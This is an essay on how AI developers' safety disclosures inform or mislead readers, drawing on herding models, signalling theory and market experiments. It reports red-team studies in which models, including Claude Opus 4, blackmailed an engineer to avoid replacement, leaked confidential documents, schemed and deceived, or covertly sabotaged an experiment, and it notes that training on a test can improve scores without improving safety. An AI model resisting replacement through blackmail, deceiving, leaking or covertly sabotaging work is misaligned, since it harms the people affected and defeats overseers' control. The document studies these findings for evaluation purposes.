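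Besides releasing or delaying a model, developers can usually limit the release to certain customers or block some uses. If a developer could adjust its caution by small degrees, its choice would reveal roughly how worried it was, and nobody would have to ignore their own test. But a few extra options do not always help. In the 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who choose a point between 0 and 1, where one end is correct and the penalty is the square of the distance from it. With tests that are right 70% of the time, following the test to one end has an expected penalty of 0.3, while choosing the midpoint has a penalty of 0.25. If the only options are the two ends and the midpoint, everyone picks the midpoint and their choices reveal nothing. With five options instead of three, the typical eventual error falls from 0.5 to below 0.2. A limited release could become a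 default like the midpoint.

Banerjee's model shows that people can herd even when they have a continuous range of options. As the survey describes it, each person chooses a point on a line and gains only by choosing exactly the right one. Some people have no evidence, and the rest have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless, but they don't know which. Copying somebody who may be exactly right is better than choosing a point nearby, so people can all settle on the same wrong point. Developers looking for a safeguard might be in this situation if only one of many designs works and designs close to it fail completely.

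Developers can also choose when to act. The survey describes a model by Jianbo Zhang (1997) in which people do not know how good each other's evidence is. The best-informed person acts first because they have the least to gain from waiting, and everyone else immediately copies them. A burst of similar releases shortly after a respected developer acts would fit this model. It would equally fit a commercial race, or several developers finishing similar tests at about the same time, so the timing of releases alone is poor evidence of herding.

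A class of model might lack a dangerous capability, have the capability with safeguards that work, or have it with safeguards that fail. Release is right unless the safeguards fail. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) analyses an abstract problem with this structure, where one action is right in two states of the world and another is right in the third. With only two states and a fixed set of actions, whether wrong herds can form does not depend on what people believed at the start, provided that they ruled nothing out. Chen found a counterexample to other economists' conjecture that this is also true with more states, at least when there are two actions.

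In Chen's example, a signal can be overwhelming evidence for the third state over either of the others separately, but never over both at once. If the third state is that an AI model's safeguards fail and the other two are harmless, developers who start out thinking each harmless state is at least as likely as failing safeguards will all release and never use their tests. From almost any other starting belief, they eventually learn the right decision. A public disclosure that moves beliefs out of that first range can therefore do lasting good, even if it doesn't settle the question. But when Chen altered the signals slightly in one direction, wrong herds became possible from every starting belief. Nobody knows enough about the accuracy of real AI safety tests to say which version is closer to the truth.

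### Wanting to agree with everyone else

Cascades require people to act in sequence. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2002) described a kind of overreliance on public information that can arise even if everyone acts at once. In their model, each person wants to be right and also close to the average opinion. Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020) explain in *Overweighting of public information in financial markets* that a public signal then contains information about both the truth and what other people believe. A private signal is less useful for predicting other people's beliefs, so people give it less weight than its accuracy deserves.

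Let *a* be the precision of the public signal and *b* the precision of each private signal, where a more precise signal has smaller errors. (Formally, precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error.) Let *r*, which is between 0 and 1, be how much each person cares about agreeing with the others, leaving 1 − *r* for being right. Someone who cared only about being right would give the public signal a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*). In Morris and Shin's model, the weight is

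*a* / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)).

If the two signals are equally precise (*a* = *b* = 1) and people care equally about being right and agreeing with each other (*r* = 0.5), they give the public signal a weight of 2/3, although its accuracy warrants 1/2.

The extra weight on the public signal builds up in steps. Suppose every developer starts by giving each signal a weight of 1/2. A developer knows that the others have seen the public signal, but it has to guess their private signals. Its best guess is its own estimate of the truth, which is halfway between its private signal and the public one. It should therefore expect the average opinion to be three-quarters of the way from its private signal to the public one. Since it cares equally about the truth and the average, it aims for a point five-eighths of the way. The others reason in the same way, so the weight on the public signal rises to 21/32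 and then continues towards 2/3.

Suppose, for example, that an outside body publishes a risk score of 70 out of 100 for a class of model, and a developer's own tests suggest 40. If the two are equally precise, the best estimate is 55. A developer that also wants to agree with its rivals will act as if the risk were 60. The larger problem is that everyone shares any error in the public score. Private errors tend to cancel out across many developers, but if the published score is 12 points too low, the average judgement will be 8 points too low, compared with 6 under proper weighting.

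### Who would want to agree?

AI developers have several plausible reasons to want to agree with each other. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues mention research by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in which managers copy each other to protect their reputations, and work by Jeffrey Zwiebel in which comparisons with competitors lead managers to stick with inferior industry standards. A head of safety who holds back a model looks overcautious if rivals release similar ones without trouble. If all the developers release their models and something goes wrong, they share the blame. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may also look at what other developers did, and some companies' safety policies depend on rivals' conduct.

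Regulators may worry that rules much stricter than other countries' will drive developers away, and that looser rules will be hard to defend after an accident. Investors have perhaps the clearest motive, because anyone who plans to sell shares soon has to care what other investors will pay. Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues discuss a 2006 model by Franklin Allen and others in which this motive is enough to make prices overweight public information, even if no one values agreement for its own sake. If OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, a widely read safety score could move their prices more than its accuracy justifies.

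But developers may sometimes want to differ from each other. A company that releases first can win customers, and one that is visibly more careful than its rivals can advertise its caution. This preference makes *r* negative in the formula. With equally precise signals and *r* = −0.5, the public signal gets a weight of only 0.4, so developers pay too little attention to it. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the decision. Developers might follow each other on which tests to run, where a common standard protects them all, and still try to differ on when to release.

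The best-known example of overreliance is investors' use of credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. Many followed ratings that turned out to be misleading, and the ratings may also have discouraged them from investigating for themselves. Safety scores could have the same effect on businesses choosing AI models. But Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues concede that the evidence for overreliance outside the laboratory is only anecdotal, and in laboratory versions of the Morris and Shin model, overreliance was milder than the theory predicts.

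### When a public signal still helps

A public signal can still be useful when people give it too much weight. In the example with equally precise signals and *r* = 0.5, the average squared error is 1 with private signals alone. Adding the public signal would cut the error to 0.5 if people weighted it properly. With overweighting the error falls to 0.56, which is still eight-ninths of the possible reduction.

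A public signal makes people's judgments less accurate than no public signal only if *a*, its precision, is less than *b*(2*r* − 1), where *b* is the precision of each private signal and *r* is the weight people put on agreeing with each other. This cannot happen if people care at least as much about being right as about agreeing. If *r* is 0.75, it happens when the public signal is less than half as precise as each private one. Lars Svensson and other economists have questioned whether overreliance matters in practice for central banks, whose announcements were at the centre of the original debate.

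A desire to agree might even improve learning. Song (2015), in *Social Learning with Coordination Motives*, modelled groups whose members act together and share their evidence. Each group sees what some earlier groups did, and each member gains when more of their own group make the same choice. In a large enough group, members may all act on fresh evidence that is too weak to persuade any one of them alone, because each wants to match the others. Later groups can then learn from what they did. But the model has several possible outcomes, and in the one Song considers most likely, larger groups do not always learn better. It is also unclear whether a handful of AI developers would count as a large group.

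If these models are roughly right, the danger from a weak but prominent safety score depends on who reads it. A customer with little evidence of its own about catastrophic risk should probably give the score most of the weight, even though it is weak. A developer with good internal tests or a regulator with confidential access to several companies has more to lose by deferring to it.

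## The case that disclosures mainly signal something about the discloser

Sceptics think a disclosure is mostly evidence about the company that publishes it. A developer decides what to publish with customers, regulators and investors in mind, so a long system card may mainly show that the developer wants to look open and can afford a large safety team. The arguments about pooling and herding both assume instead that a disclosure is evidence about how dangerous a model is.

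The 2025 transparency index gives this view some support. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues found that the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, and that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports for the index. They conclude that scores depend a good deal on how much effort a company puts in. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI from second to second-to-last. A reader can learn about a company's priorities and customers from these scores, but not whether IBM's models are less dangerous than xAI's.

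### When testing reveals a careful developer

The economist Michael Spence set out the standard model of signalling in 1973, using education as his example. A degree can show employers that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, as long as studying is harder for less able people.

Outside testing could work the same way for AI developers. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and customers can't tell which are which. A developer sells $50 million more if customers are sure it is careful than if they are sure it is careless, and between those extremes its sales rise in proportion to their confidence that it is careful. Outside testing costs a careful developer $20 million, mostly in staff time and a short delay. It costs a careless developer $80 million, because the testers find more faults that it has to deal with before release.

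A careful developer then gains $30 million by inviting testers in, while a careless one would lose $30 million. Only careful developers invite testers in, so customers can trust the signal. Testing separates the two types if the gain from being believed careful is more than testing costs a careful developer but less than it costs a careless one.

Now suppose that developers can choose the tests and veto what the testers publish. The cost of testing falls to $5 million for a careful developer and $10 million for a careless one. If both types test, customers learn nothing from it and still think that any developer is as likely to be careful as careless. That belief is worth $25 million to each developer, while a developer that refused testing would look careless and get nothing. Both types therefore test, and the careful developer ends up $5 million worse off than if outside testing did not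 exist, unless the tests help it to fix something.

Many real signals probably fall between these extremes. If testing costs a careless developer $40 million, one in four careless developers will test in equilibrium, and customers should be 80% sure that a developer that tests is careful.

Testing can also stop distinguishing careful developers from careless ones if a reputation for care becomes more valuable. At the original costs of $20 million and $80 million, both types would test if being believed careful were worth $200 million. If OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, investors may reward the appearance of care more generously, and careless developers would then be willing to pay more to imitate careful ones.

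Even a disclosure that perfectly revealed whether a developer is careful would be only indirect evidence about its models. Suppose half of all models come from careful developers, and 20% of those are dangerous, compared with 40% of the rest. Learning that a model's developer is careful then lowers the estimated risk from 30% to 20%. Test results could change the estimate much more, but only if the testers can publish them.

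### Which disclosures are hard to fake

Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, have applied the idea of costly signals to AI. They define these as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. They describe four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models.
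- Sunk costs are built in from the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
- Instalment costs come later, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. One example is investment in models whose workings people can understand more easily.

Not all of these would separate careful developers from careless ones. A testing laboratory costs about the same whoever builds it, so it may show mainly that a developer is rich. A promise to delay release after a failed test is more promising, because it mainly burdens developers that would not have delayed anyway. But outsiders must be able to see whether the test failed, or a careless developer can make the promise as safely as a careful one. Continuing outside access, such as METR's at Anthropic, is probably harder to fake than a single test, since a careless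 developer would have to hide its problems for as long as the access lasted. CSET also warns that companies may weigh these sacrifices differently from governments, so an official may misjudge how much a company has given up.

A developer gives up almost nothing when it first publishes a statement of principle. But Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosures create a record against which people can check the developer's later claims and conduct, which could make a broken promise embarrassing. They also cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Disclosure might therefore make a developer more careful, even if the developer began disclosing for public relations.

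A developer that is careless about safety can just as easily score well on benchmarks it chooses for itself. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities. The title is their term for presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. A careless developer can raise such a score just by building a more capable model, which it wanted to do anyway.

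### What a developer risks by publishing

Publishing a bad result can cost a developer much more than running the test did. The result may show that the developer knew about a danger before release, which someone suing the developer would otherwise have to prove. Customers may switch to a rival that has the same flaw but hasn't disclosed it. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer may attract public or regulatory scrutiny if it admits that its models work inside the company with little human oversight. They suggest publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders, but concede that those readers might still find the practices concerning.

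These costs may be highest for careful developers, because those that look harder for problems have more to report. Suppose bad headlines cost the careful developer in the first example another $40 million. Testing now costs it $60 million for a gain of $50 million, so it stops testing, and customers no longer have a signal.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic took this kind of risk in May 2025, when it published a 120-page system card with its new model, Claude Opus 4. In one group of tests, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs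 even when the emails said the new system shared its values, and more often when they implied the new system had different values.

Anthropic also explained in the system card that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other choices, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models.

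Another part of the card was at least as unflattering. Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model for Anthropic and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed most of this to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, and believed it had largely fixed the problem, partly by restoring training data it had accidentally left out. Publishing this had little obvious benefit for the company apart from a reputation for candour.

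Many journalists presented blackmail as a trait of Anthropic's model, as Axios did in the headline *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, wrote that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened", though she made clear that the test was fictional. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* mentioned the forced choice only in the body of the article. It also quoted Aengus Lynch, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had written that "It's not just Claude" and that blackmail appeared in leading models generally.

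*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reports that some people on social media pointed out that the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman thought the backlash was likely to make other developers less forthcoming. Her examples were OpenAI, which had released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model, and Google, which had published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model. Both cases came before the headlines about Claude, so they show that developers already disclosed unevenly, but they can't show that the backlash made this worse.

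The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *The integrity behind ethical AI* took a kinder view, crediting people's critical thinking and everyday virtues with catching the problem. Readers could therefore take the same disclosure as evidence of a bad model or of a good company, but either way they learned little about other companies' models.

### What happened when Anthropic tested other models

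In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported similar tests on 16 models from several developers. Each model again managed email at a fictional company. In some versions it faced replacement, in some its assigned goal of serving American interests conflicted with the company's new direction, and in some it faced both. In another scenario, it could leak confidential documents to a supposed competitor. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model.

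| Model | Blackmail, when facing replacement and a conflict of goals | Blackmail, when facing replacement only | Leaking documents, with a conflict of goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |

Twelve of the 16 models chose blackmail more than half the time when they faced both pressures, and none did so when they faced neither. A customer who had switched from Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro because of the headlines would have gained almost nothing on the main test. Switching to GPT-4.1 would have avoided blackmail when replacement was the only threat, but GPT-4.1 was much more likely to leak documents.

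The figures are a poor basis for ranking companies. Anthropic repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, misbehave, but it did not look for situations in which other developers' models would misbehave and Claude would not. It also knew of no such misbehaviour in real use.

The mistake in May was to treat silence about the other models as a clean result. Suppose developer A reports a flaw, and there is an 80% chance that its cause is common to the whole industry. If it is, developer B's model has the flaw too. If not, there is a 10% chance that B's model has it. The reader should put the probability for B at 82%, only 18 points below A. A reader who leaves B at 10% sees a gap of 90 points, and so penalizes A for its candour five times as much as the evidence justifies.

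Press coverage changed once there were results for several companies. Nolan's headline this time, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025), was about the industry. The legal commentator Peter Salib wrote in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025) that essentially every model tested was willing to attempt blackmail or other harmful acts.

A sceptic could reply that Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that its rivals' models did the same thing. A member of its alignment team also later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in a remark reproduced by Willison (2026), that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", policymakers in particular. Since Anthropic chose blackmail partly for effect, there is good reason to doubt that it is a typical behaviour. There is less reason to doubt the measurements, because Anthropic released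 its code so that others could repeat the experiments, and its own model had the joint highest blackmail rate on the main test.

### When a good score is cheap

The blackmail test also shows how a developer can get a good score without making its model much safer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix the behaviour. The company first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system behaving well in situations similar to the test, which reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples that included ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of these cut it to about 1%.

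But training so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on broader measures that the researchers had kept separate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The researchers also tried training on conversations in which Claude advises people who face ethical dilemmas. This produced the same improvement on the blackmail test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better on a broader assessment.

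Two developers could therefore report the same near-perfect score after doing very different things, and a customer could not tell from the score which model was safer. Ren and colleagues were concerned about scores that improve with general capability, but here the score improves because the developer trains for the test. This is easier with a famous test because developers know what it looks like. Anthropic's account of its shortcut is more informative than the score, and a developer interested only in appearances would have left it out.

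### Reading disclosures with the incentives in mind

Defenders of disclosure can accept that developers are self-interested and still think that readers learn from their disclosures, especially from admissions of fault. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a serious fault. A developer with a sound model always announces that it is safe, while a developer with a faulty one makes the same announcement 80% of the time and admits the fault the other 20%. The announcement raises the probability that the model is sound only from 50% to 56%, but an admission shows that the model is faulty, provided that developers never invent faults.

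Some admissions are also advertisements. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had revealed a model called Mythos in April 2026 but held back models of that class from the public, partly because it considered Mythos too dangerous to release. A developer that says its model is extremely good at getting past cyber defences is also saying that the model is extremely capable. Holding the model back was a stronger signal than the statement alone, because it presumably meant giving up sales. Accidentally leaving out training data doesn't make a developer look impressive, so readers have less reason to suspect that admitting it is marketing.

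A reader can apply the same caution when a developer's staff report on a rival. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 models in a simulated AI company, run by a group that included researchers from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. The other 11 models intervened covertly only once in 220 runs, although several, including Anthropic's, often interfered openly. The researchers warned that 20 runs were too few to rank models, and that they had developed the scenario mainly by experimenting on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They also published all 240 transcripts, which a reader can check if they suspect Anthropic of drawing attention to Google's problem. Concluding that covert sabotage is Google's problem alone would repeat the mistake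 people made about Claude in May 2025.

There is very little evidence on whether developers gained or lost by being candid in 2026. The clearest case is Claude Fable 5, the Mythos-class model that Anthropic released to the public in June. AI researchers and other users objected to one of its safeguards, which Fortune described as "buried" in a 319-page safety document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that critics accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that Anthropic backed down.

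This was at least partly a penalty for concealment, because critics complained that the limits were covert. But it also looks like a penalty for candour, since they had found the safeguard in Anthropic's own document. A developer could conclude that it should explain such limits prominently or that it should leave them out of the document altogether.

No published study seems to have measured how disclosures like these affect a developer's sales. In late 2025, several months after the blackmail headlines, Wan and colleagues described Anthropic as one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history. The headlines evidently did not ruin the company, but nobody knows whether it would have grown faster without disclosing the result.

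## Whether groups combine scattered evidence well in experiments

Economists have tested theories of pooling and herding mainly by paying students to trade or guess in a laboratory. The experimenters give participants private signals and know the right answer, so they can measure how much of the scattered evidence ends up in a price or a decision. None of the experiments described here used AI safety disclosures.

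### Traders who know the answer between them

In 1988, Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder published the best-known experiment of this kind. People traded a certificate that paid a dividend at the end of each round, based on which of three states, X, Y or Z, had come up at random. If the state was X, the experimenters told half the traders that it was not Y and the other half that it was not Z. No trader knew the state, but any two with different clues could have worked it out together. Two AI developers would be in a similar position if each had ruled out a different cause of the same fault.

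In one version, the certificate was worth 50, 240 or 490 francs (the laboratory's currency), each equally likely. A trader who knows that it isn't worth 240 should value it at 270, midway between 50 and 490. One who knows that it isn't worth 490 should value it at 145, and one who knows that it isn't worth 50 should value it at 365.

Suppose the certificate is really worth 50. Half the traders then value it at 270 and the other half at 145. If they all rely only on their own clues, the first group will pay up to 270, and the price will settle there. But a thoughtful trader would notice that nobody is offering between 270 and 365. Anyone who knew that the certificate wasn't worth 50 would pay up to 365, so no trader can know that, and the certificate must be worth 50.

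Economists call this second kind of reasoning "rational expectations" and call the theory that traders use only their own clues "prior information." Plott and Sunder considered a third theory, "maximin," in which cautious traders pay no more than the lowest value consistent with their clue.

| True value | Price under rational expectations | Price under prior information | Price under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
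| 50 | 50 | 270 | 50 |
| 240 | 240 | 365 | 240 |
| 490 | 490 | 365 | 240 |

Rational expectations is the only model under which an outsider can always read the true value from the price. Under the prior information model, the price is 365 whether the certificate is worth 240 or 490.

Plott and Sunder found that rational expectations predicted prices best in two kinds of market. In one, every trader received the same dividends. In the other, dividends differed between traders, but they could trade a separate claim on each state, which paid out only if that state occurred. When dividends differed and there was only a single certificate to trade, prices did not reflect the combined evidence. Plott and Sunder concluded only that markets can combine scattered evidence. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*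 that later economists often cited them as showing that markets do combine it.

### A failed replication and a better market

Corgnet and colleagues registered their plan in advance and repeated the two kinds of market that had worked in the original study. They recruited 144 students and ran 20 sessions, four times as many as the original. They used the same sequence of random states, and the auctioneer did not know what price rational expectations predicted.

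In the replication, prices did not fit rational expectations better than they fit the other two theories, prior information and maximin. They were further from the predictions of rational expectations than from those of prior information, by a margin that would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Prices did move towards the rational expectations prediction more often than towards the prior information prediction, but not more often than towards the maximin prediction. In the seventh round of one market, a claim was worth 230 francs to the traders who valued it most. Its average price was 215 francs in 1988 and 98 in the replication.

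Corgnet and colleagues also calculated how much the two results should shift a reader's belief that rational expectations predicts prices in these markets better than prior information does.

| Belief before either experiment | After the 1988 result | After the replication as well |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.95% | 16% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% |
| 50% | 95% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.02% |

The calculation again uses Bayes' rule. The original experiment had about a 95% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, so its positive result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 19. The replication was so large that it would miss an effect of the original size less than once in 10,000 attempts, so its failure is very strong evidence against that effect. But if the true effect is smaller than it looked in 1988, the replication could more easily have missed it, and the last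 column is too pessimistic.

The choice of participants may also have affected the results. Corgnet and colleagues drew on a different pool of people from Plott and Sunder, and they cite other research in which prices were more accurate when traders scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. Professional investors might do better than the students did, though they also have more complicated motives.

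The researchers then tried a market with both helpful features. All traders received the same dividends, and they could trade a separate claim on each state. Traders can more easily see what others know in such a market. If the state is X, traders who know that it isn't Y will sell the Y claim at almost any price, and those who know that it isn't Z will do the same with the Z claim. Both claims become cheap, so traders can infer that the state is X. When dividends differ, a low price may only mean that the claim would pay its sellers a small dividend.

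Rational expectations fitted prices best in all eight sessions of this new market. The last time each state came up, prices were on average 48 francs from the true values, 127 from the predictions of prior information and 167 from those of maximin. Sessions still varied a good deal, with an average error of less than 1 franc in one and 108 in another.

Traders also needed practice. In one version, the claim on Z was worth 525 francs when the state was Z, but it traded at an average of 230 the first time that happened. It averaged 428 and 531 the next two times. After each round, the traders learned the true state and collected their dividends, so they could find out what they had misread.

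By the same formula, a reader who started at 50% should now be 95% confident that this kind of market combines scattered evidence. The reader should have been equally confident in Plott and Sunder's markets in 1988, so Corgnet and colleagues ask for independent replication. The published version of their study, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2022), concludes that aggregation is fragile and that people should expect it only in limited circumstances.

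A safety score that combines several risks into one number is a little like the single certificate, because a reader who sees it fall can't tell which risk has grown. Separate scores for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would be more like separate claims. This is only an analogy, since the students were trading on the states, not interpreting scores.

The successful design closely resembles a prediction market, where people trade claims that pay out if a stated event happens. Corgnet and colleagues cite evidence that the Iowa Electronic Markets have predicted elections better than traditional polls, and that prediction markets were more accurate than the average forecast from polls in a study of 261 economic and political events. Google, Ford and Hewlett-Packard have run such markets internally. In all these cases, somebody could eventually check whether the event had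 happened.

### When only one trader has the evidence

In Plott and Sunder's markets, half the traders had each clue, whereas an AI developer's unpublished test result is known only to that developer.

Shachat and Srinivasan (2011) studied markets with evidence this concentrated. Eight people traded a claim for nine rounds, and a new signal about its value arrived after each of the first eight. In one version, everyone saw every signal. In another, each signal went to a single trader, with the traders taking turns. Prices in the second version did not reflect the private signals at all and often stuck at an arbitrary level, which Shachat and Srinivasan call a price cascade. This pattern persisted when two traders received each signal and changed only when four did.

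This strengthens the case for publishing test results as well as decisions, because a company that quietly becomes more cautious after a bad result may have little effect on what everyone else believes. It is less clear how widely a result has to circulate, since half of eight students may not be comparable to half of an industry.

### When evidence costs money

Participants in the experiments so far got their evidence free, but real testing is expensive. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that this creates a paradox. If prices already reflected everything anybody knew, nobody could recover the cost of gathering more evidence by trading on it, so nobody would gather any, and there would be no evidence for prices to reflect. Prices therefore have to remain somewhat inaccurate to make collecting evidence worthwhile.

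*Information (Non)Aggregation in Markets with Costly Signal Acquisition* (2018), by Corgnet, Deck and two other economists, tested markets in which traders had to buy their signals. The six versions of the experiment varied the cost, and the economists concluded that markets fail to combine costly information. According to the excerpts in Macrosynergy's *Information inefficiency in market experiments*, the 240 participants bought more signals when signals were cheaper, and more signals made prices more accurate. But average prices varied little with the asset's value, even in the sessions with the most information. An observer who knew the usual price level could still learn something from small movements away from it.

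Signals helped buyers trade better, but the buyers gained less than the signals cost. People also bought fewer signals when they could see others buying them. Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues found a similar result in their experiment. Traders who bought no signals earned more than average, and in markets without a free signal, those who bought three or more did not recover the cost.

Sharing evidence can also discourage people from collecting it. Halim, Riyanto and Roy (2017), in *Costly Information Acquisition, Social Networks and Asset Prices*, let traders see signals that their neighbours in a network had bought, and found that traders bought fewer signals themselves. A small AI developer might similarly wait for a larger one to publish a safety test instead of running its own. That would be sensible if their models were alike, but otherwise the result might not apply to the small developer's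 model.

### What a free public signal did to prices

In their main experiment, Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues gave traders free public signals and let them buy private ones, much as a customer can look up a model's published score or pay for its own test. They recruited 118 students and split them into seven groups of 15 and one of 13. Each group traded in ten three-minute markets. The asset paid 10 units or nothing, with equal probability. Each private signal cost 4 units and was right 80% of the time.

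The experiment had four versions, with 20 markets in each. In one, traders had no free signal. In two others, they all received the same free signal and knew that everyone had it. That signal was right 80% of the time in one version and 70% in the other. In the last version, everyone received the same free signal, which was right 80% of the time, but nobody knew that the others had received it too. Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues call this a common signal.

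| Free signal | How accurate prices became |
|---|---|
| None | Almost 90% |
| Public, right 80% of the time | About 70% |
| Public, right 70% of the time | About 80% |
| Common, right 80% of the time | Similar to having no free signal |

At 90% accuracy, the price was on average 1 unit from the asset's true value, and at 70% it was 3 units away. Giving people free, relevant information therefore roughly tripled the average error when they all knew they shared it.

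Traders bought significantly fewer private signals in all three versions with a free one, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because they still had enough evidence between them. If correct private signals outnumber wrong ones by three, the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of the correct answer. In all but one of the markets, an observer who could see every signal would have been more than 95% sure of the answer. Traders also bought the fewest signals in the version with the common signal, where prices were about as accurate as with no free signal.

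The common signal isolates the effect of knowing what other people have seen. It was the same as the 80% public signal as evidence about the asset, except that traders could not use it to predict each other's beliefs. Since accuracy recovered with the common signal, the earlier loss of accuracy must have come mainly from traders thinking about each other's beliefs, rather than from overrating the signal as evidence.

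Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues sketch how this could happen. If the public signal points to a dividend of zero, traders who have bought no signals of their own will value the asset at 2, since there is still a 20% chance that it pays 10. A trader with strong private evidence that it will pay 10 can offer them slightly more than 2 and keep the difference. As long as enough uninformed traders are willing to sell, the price will stay near 2. A regulator who looked only at the price would then learn less than the best-informed traders knew.

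The public signal made prices less accurate even when it was correct. When it correctly pointed to 10, the signal alone justified a price of 8, while the combined evidence supported a price of 10. Prices tended to stay closer to 8.

These results only partly fit Morris and Shin's theory of overweighting. In the theory, people overweight a public signal because they gain from agreeing with each other, but the students earned nothing for agreeing. The theory also predicts harm only from relatively imprecise public signals, yet the more accurate signal did more harm. With the weaker signal, there was no clear evidence of overweighting, and accuracy was only marginally worse than with no free signal. Perhaps people found it easier to depart from a signal they knew was weaker than the ones they could buy.

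Other experiments also suggest that prices reflect public information better than private information. In a 2019 meta-analysis cited by Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues, Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth found that prices reflected almost all public information but little private information.

The most effective policy in the experiment would be to give each investor the same information privately, though Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in financial markets. It might be slightly more realistic in AI, where a government institute could confidentially warn each developer about the same flaw. Developers would probably guess that their rivals had received the warning too. Any that didn't guess this might mistake a rival's reaction for independent confirmation.

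### Do people follow others too much?

In experiments on cascades, participants learn from each other's guesses instead of from prices. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reported the classic version in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They asked students to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. One urn contained two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other contained the reverse, so a single draw pointed to the correct urn two-thirds of the time. Each student privately saw one draw, heard the earlier students' guesses and then announced their own.

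As in the example with developers, a third student who hears two guesses of "a" should ignore their own draw of "b", and Anderson and Holt's students often did. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses were lopsided enough to start one. Some of these cascades led students to the wrong urn, as the theory predicts.

But the larger body of evidence suggests that people usually follow others too little. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Georg Weizsäcker combined data from 13 such experiments. The combined data let him estimate which guess was most likely to be right in each situation, allowing for earlier players' mistakes. When the best guess went against a player's own signal, players earned only 53% of the money available, barely more than they would have by tossing a coin. The average player abandoned their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong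 were at least 2 to 1, though anything better than even odds should have been enough.

This would make cascades among developers start later. In the earlier example of nine developers, the third released despite a warning from its own test, because the odds were still 7 to 3 in favour of safety. Suppose instead that developers mistakenly do the opposite of what their own tests suggest 10% of the time. The two earlier releases are then weaker evidence, and after the third developer's own warning the odds are only about 1.6 to 1 in favour of safety. It should still release, but if it behaved like Weizsäcker's average player, it would trust its own test and delay its release. If the third developer's test were clean and it released, the fourth would face odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of safety after a warning, and would release too.

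People who stubbornly follow their own evidence help those who come later. When the third developer delays, others can infer that its test probably gave a warning. But the third developer is more likely to be wrong.

People overweight public signals in market experiments but underweight other people's choices in these urn experiments. One difference is that a player learning from someone else's guess has to work out what that person probably saw and how sensibly they used it. Traders can also profit by predicting what others will pay, whereas a player guessing which urn was used gains only by being right. A developer might therefore give too much weight to a published safety score and too little to a rival's unexplained decision to delay a model. Neither kind of experiment reliably shows how large these errors would be for a company with its own safety team and far more to lose than a student.

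### Share prices after the Challenger accident

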